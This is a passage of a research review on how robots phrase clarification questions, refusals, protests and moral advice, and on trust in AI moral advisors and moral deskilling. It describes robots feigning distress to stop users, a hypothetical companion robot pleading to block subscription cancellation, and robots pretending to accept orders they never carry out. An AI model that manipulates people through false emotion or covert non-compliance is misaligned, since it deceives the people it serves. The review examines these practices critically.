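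After Pepper asked which computer to knock over, participants considered the act more permissible than before and thought that Pepper did too. On both questions, ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the "inspect" group. Psychologists call that a large effect, but each group had only 29 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

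Jackson and Williams point out that only one group in this design heard a person ask for something wrong, and that request could have changed people's views whatever Pepper said. Their later experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), removed this problem. Each of 80 Americans watched one of two videos, both of which begin with an employee alone in an office telling Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one in the first video, and says in the second that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. Participants who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible than those who heard the refusal. Because the request was the same in both videos, the difference in ratings came from Pepper's reply.

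The evidence is much stronger for an effect on participants' beliefs about Pepper's view of the theft than for an effect on their own view. Jackson and Williams report a Bayes factor of about 12,900 for the first effect and only 18.7 for the second. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit the predicted effect than no effect. No group heard the request without a reply, so the question may have weakened people's objection to stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it.

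It is also unclear what participants inferred. Someone who heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over may have supposed that the computers were not important, or that Pepper's makers had a good reason to allow it. Those are beliefs about the facts, which a person can change without changing her moral standards. Both experiments surveyed participants a few minutes after a video, and did not measure whether anyone became more willing to damage or steal something, or whether the effect lasted until the next day.

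Jackson and Williams also wrote software to prevent the problem. Before replying to an ambiguous order, the robot simulates each possible meaning and checks whether it would be forbidden or impossible. What it says depends on how many meanings pass:

- If none passes, the robot refuses and gives its reason for rejecting each one.
- If one passes, the robot says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it. Told to fetch "the vase" when it may not touch the fragile one, it fetches the plastic one.
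- If several pass, the robot asks which the person meant and mentions only those.

With this software, the care robot would refuse the daughter's order without asking about flavours, if someone had listed giving medication secretly as a forbidden act. The rule for commands with only one acceptable meaning is riskier. A wrong guess might only waste a minute if the robot is fetching a vase, but it could injure a patient if the robot is bringing a nurse a drug. Jackson and Williams suggest that robots should ask for confirmation before acting when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

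### Protesting against an order

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had people give orders to a real robot to test whether its objections would stop them, which ratings of a video do not show. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) summarises the experiments.

The robot was a Nao, the model the Andersons used for medication reminders. Each participant had to tell it to knock over several towers of coloured drinks cans. The robot was just finishing the red tower when the participant met it. It knocked over the other towers when told to, but protested when the participant chose the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

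When the robot protested about the red tower, nearly all the participants who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Most of those who came back to the red tower tried the order again, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. Briggs and Scheutz found a similar effect whether or not the protesting robot had built the tower itself, and whether it spoke or used text. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) reported initial results in which a more human appearance did not significantly change how people behaved either.

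These experiments measured what people did, so they are better evidence than a survey would be that a robot's protests can get people to stop. They are weaker evidence of moral influence, because knocking over cans harms nobody. People may have stopped because they felt sorry for the robot, because insisting was awkward, or because they thought it had broken down. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so it did no moral reasoning itself.

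Showing distress is also a questionable way for a robot to stop someone. The robot feels none, so the display works partly by giving a false impression. A company could exploit the same display, for example by making a companion robot plead when its owner tries to cancel a subscription. Briggs and colleagues also raise the problem of deception, but for robots that pretend to accept an improper order and then never carry it out. People who discover the pretence may stop trusting the robot. A robot that plainly refuses avoids both kinds of deception.

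Designers should also think before copying the robot's eventual compliance. Users who learn that it complies after three repeated requests may treat its objections as a delay. Complying might suit a robot that is only warning its owner about a waste of time, but the daughter should not be able to get the tablet into the yoghurt by asking repeatedly.

### How strongly should a robot object?

A refusal can also offend people. Linguists who study politeness use the word "face" for the public self-image people want to protect. A robot that refuses a person's order on moral grounds threatens that person's face because it both expresses disapproval of what the person wants and obstructs it. Briggs and colleagues expected people to prefer a robot whose bluntness matched the seriousness of the wrong.

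In one study, 58 Americans watched videos in which the robot Pepper teaches two people the board game Battleship. When one player leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. In the mild reply, Pepper asks whether the player is sure about making such a request. In the rebuke, it says that the player shouldn't ask and that it's wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

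| Request | Mild reply | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about how to win | About right; no clear drop in liking | Too harsh; people liked Pepper less |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough; no clear drop in liking | About right; no clear drop in liking |

The results support varying tact with the seriousness of the wrong, but the evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint was stronger than the evidence that the mild reply was too weak for the wallet. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure how serious a request is should choose the milder reply. This is sensible advice for a robot that needs people to like it, but the experiment did not measure which reply was more likely to stop the player from opening the wallet, and a designer might accept some dislike to prevent a theft.

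Pepper's choice of reply had no effect on how wrong people thought the request was. Briggs and colleagues think this is because neither reply suggested that Pepper would look in the wallet, which could explain why the result differs from that of the cash box experiment. If they are right, designers can make a refusal as gentle as they like as long as nobody could mistake it for agreement. Asking the daughter "Would he mind?" might be mistaken for agreement, because it implies that the robot will help if she says no.

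#### When should a robot explain its refusal?

People need to know why a robot is refusing because it might do so for many reasons. Briggs and Scheutz list five questions that a robot should ask itself before it accepts an order:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do so now, given its other tasks?
4. Does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Would doing it break a moral or social rule?

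If the robot only says "I can't", the daughter may think that it is unable to open the yoghurt, and open it herself. If it says that her father has refused the tablet and that hiding it would deceive him, she knows why it objects and can correct it if it is wrong. Her father may have trouble swallowing and have asked her to mix the tablet into his food. Then there is no deception, and the remaining question is whether a pharmacist would allow it.

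A robot can easily miss such facts, so Briggs and colleagues recommend that it soften its reply or ask questions when it is unsure what is happening or what the person intends. The question should be about the missing fact (for example, "Does he know about this?"), because a question about something else, such as "Strawberry or vanilla?", could create a misunderstanding instead of clearing one up.

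These experiments did not compare the same refusal with and without a reason, so the case for explaining refusals rests mainly on argument. They also did not test whether a robot's social position matters. Briggs and colleagues suspect that a strong rebuke has less effect when the robot gives it to a superior. Nurses might accept a rebuke from a hospital's safety system but resent one from a robot that delivers towels.

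#### Refusals written by language models

In 2021, Briggs and colleagues warned against using language models such as GPT-3 to phrase a robot's refusals, because the models produced text without regard for its accuracy or how people would interpret it. The warning is partly out of date, since newer models refuse many harmful requests and can follow an instruction to be tactful. But a robot run by a large language model may word the same refusal differently each time, whereas Pepper and Nao gave replies that researchers had scripted or rule-based software had produced. One clumsy wording could suggest that the robot is willing to comply. Tact also does not help if the model fails to object at all, as happened when Hundt's team asked models about taking away people's wheelchairs and canes.

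### Advising people to be honest

A robot can refuse to help someone do wrong, but if she doesn't need its help, it can only try to persuade her not to. *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot's moral advice would stop people from cheating in a die-rolling game with a cash bonus.

Before the game, participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, watched a video of either a Nao robot or a human. Some heard no advice. The others heard one of three statements, each based on a different moral theory:

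| Theory | Advice |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Cheating to increase your bonus is wrong |
| Virtue ethics | Cheating to increase your bonus will make you a cheater |
| Confucian role ethics | A good member of the Mechanical Turk community would not cheat |

Confucian role ethics derives people's duties from their roles and relationships, such as parent, colleague or neighbour. Advice based on it reduced cheating when it came from a human, but none of the three statements reduced cheating when the robot gave them.

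The failure of the robot's advice is informative because Kim's team measured actual cheating for money. However, the participants watched a video, and a robot in the same room might have had more influence. The success of the human's role-based advice also needs to be replicated, because the team tested three statements with two advisers and so had six chances to find an effect. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

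The result is discouraging for the talking car that Laschke and colleagues imagined, which would argue with its owner about short trips. It is compatible with the tower experiment, because participants there needed the robot's cooperation and gained little by insisting, whereas participants in the die game could ignore the advice and collect the money.

### Trust in artificial moral advisors

People may also ask a machine for advice. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what someone should do in a moral dilemma but leaves the decision to them. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, to test whether people would trust such an advisor.

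The first study had 1,008 participants in the United Kingdom. Each read two dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. In one, the death was the means of saving them. For example, people hiding from soldiers could stay hidden only by smothering a crying baby. In the other, the death was a side effect, for example of diverting poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier. Participants first said what they thought was right. Half then read a recommendation from a human expert, and the rest read one from an AI. Utilitarian advisors recommended the killing for the greater good, and non-utilitarian advisors rejected it on the grounds that killing is wrong.

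Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI in future and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. They trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones when the death was a means to an end, and more when it was a side effect.

Much of that pattern arises because people trust advisors who agree with them. About 70% of participants favoured the killing when it was a side effect, but only 42% did when it was a means. When Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, people trusted non-utilitarian advisors slightly more in both kinds of dilemma, with no clear difference between human and AI advisors.

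An AI advisor therefore has two disadvantages. Participants expected AI to make utilitarian decisions, so they may distrust it for a view it has not expressed. They also gave it less credit for good advice, as if it had been right by luck. Even people who agreed with the AI's recommendation expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human advisor.

People who distrust moral advice from a chatbot may still be persuaded by it. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment in which Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's answer to a trolley problem. Participants were more likely to accept pushing one man to his death to save others if the answer had endorsed it. The effect was the same when the researchers said a human advisor had written the answer.

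That experiment measured opinions about an imaginary case, where changing one's mind has no consequences, while the die game measured behaviour with money at stake. Myers and Everett's first study also used imaginary cases, gave a few sentences of advice, and measured trust with a single question. A patient who had used the same advisor for a year could judge it by its past advice, which might matter more than whether it is a machine.

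### Moral skill

If people come to rely on such machines, they may lose their own skill at moral judgement, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins warned. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling, and it comes from a lack of practice. A nurse who has dealt with many refusals learns to tell a frightened patient from one with a settled conviction. If a robot handles most refusals, a new nurse will have fewer chances to learn this. She will then be less able to notice when the robot's advice is bad or to take over when it fails.

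*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore, Vallor and colleagues, 2022) discusses a design for a moral advisor by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. The user would enter her moral principles, and the advisor would work out what they imply in each situation. Critics note that she would only have to accept or reject the answer, not understand how it followed from her principles.

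Liu and colleagues think the danger is real, but that users need not passively accept the advice. A user can also ignore it or ask someone else, and deciding which to do takes some judgement. The researchers' more basic objection to the design is that people do not have one fixed set of principles to enter. Someone might tell the advisor to avoid racial discrimination and also to favour minority-owned businesses. Her priorities will also change with experience, and the advisor may keep applying the old ones. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of moral thinking, but the advisor is designed to correct it as an error.

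Supporters reply that a machine could train moral judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that a machine's advice will make people examine their principles. If a woman says she wants to be more altruistic and the advisor tells her to give away most of her spare income, she may reconsider how she spends her money or how altruistic she wants to be. Other philosophers propose a Socratic assistant, which would use dialogue to help users reason instead of recommending an action. It might ask the nurse what the patient said when he refused, and whether he had refused before.

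Neither side has much direct evidence. The Air France pilots who were out of practice at flying by hand are an imperfect comparison, because flying is a specialised skill that pilots use only at work. A nurse who leaves one kind of moral decision to a robot still gets practice at others, as Formosa and Ryan expect. She might lose only her skill with refusals, but that loss would still matter to her patients.

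*Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared robots that appealed to rules with robots that appealed to people's roles. The results suggest that appeals to roles may work better when people also do reflection exercises, and that a chance to practise afterwards may help people grow into their roles. This gives some support to the idea that robots could train people's moral judgement, but the experiment was designed to test whether people complied with what their roles required, and people who comply because a robot reminded them have not necessarily become better at judging for themselves.

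Researchers could test the two predictions by following new nurses for a year. One group would see the robot's recommendation for each refusal, a second would record their own view before seeing it, and a third would work without the robot. All of them would then judge new cases alone, including some where the robot had given plainly bad advice. If the first group did worst, the result would support Vallor's prediction. If the second did better than the third, it would support the hope that the robot can train its users. Until someone runs such a study, designers could let users give their own view first whenever there is time, since this takes a few seconds and keeps the nurse in practice.
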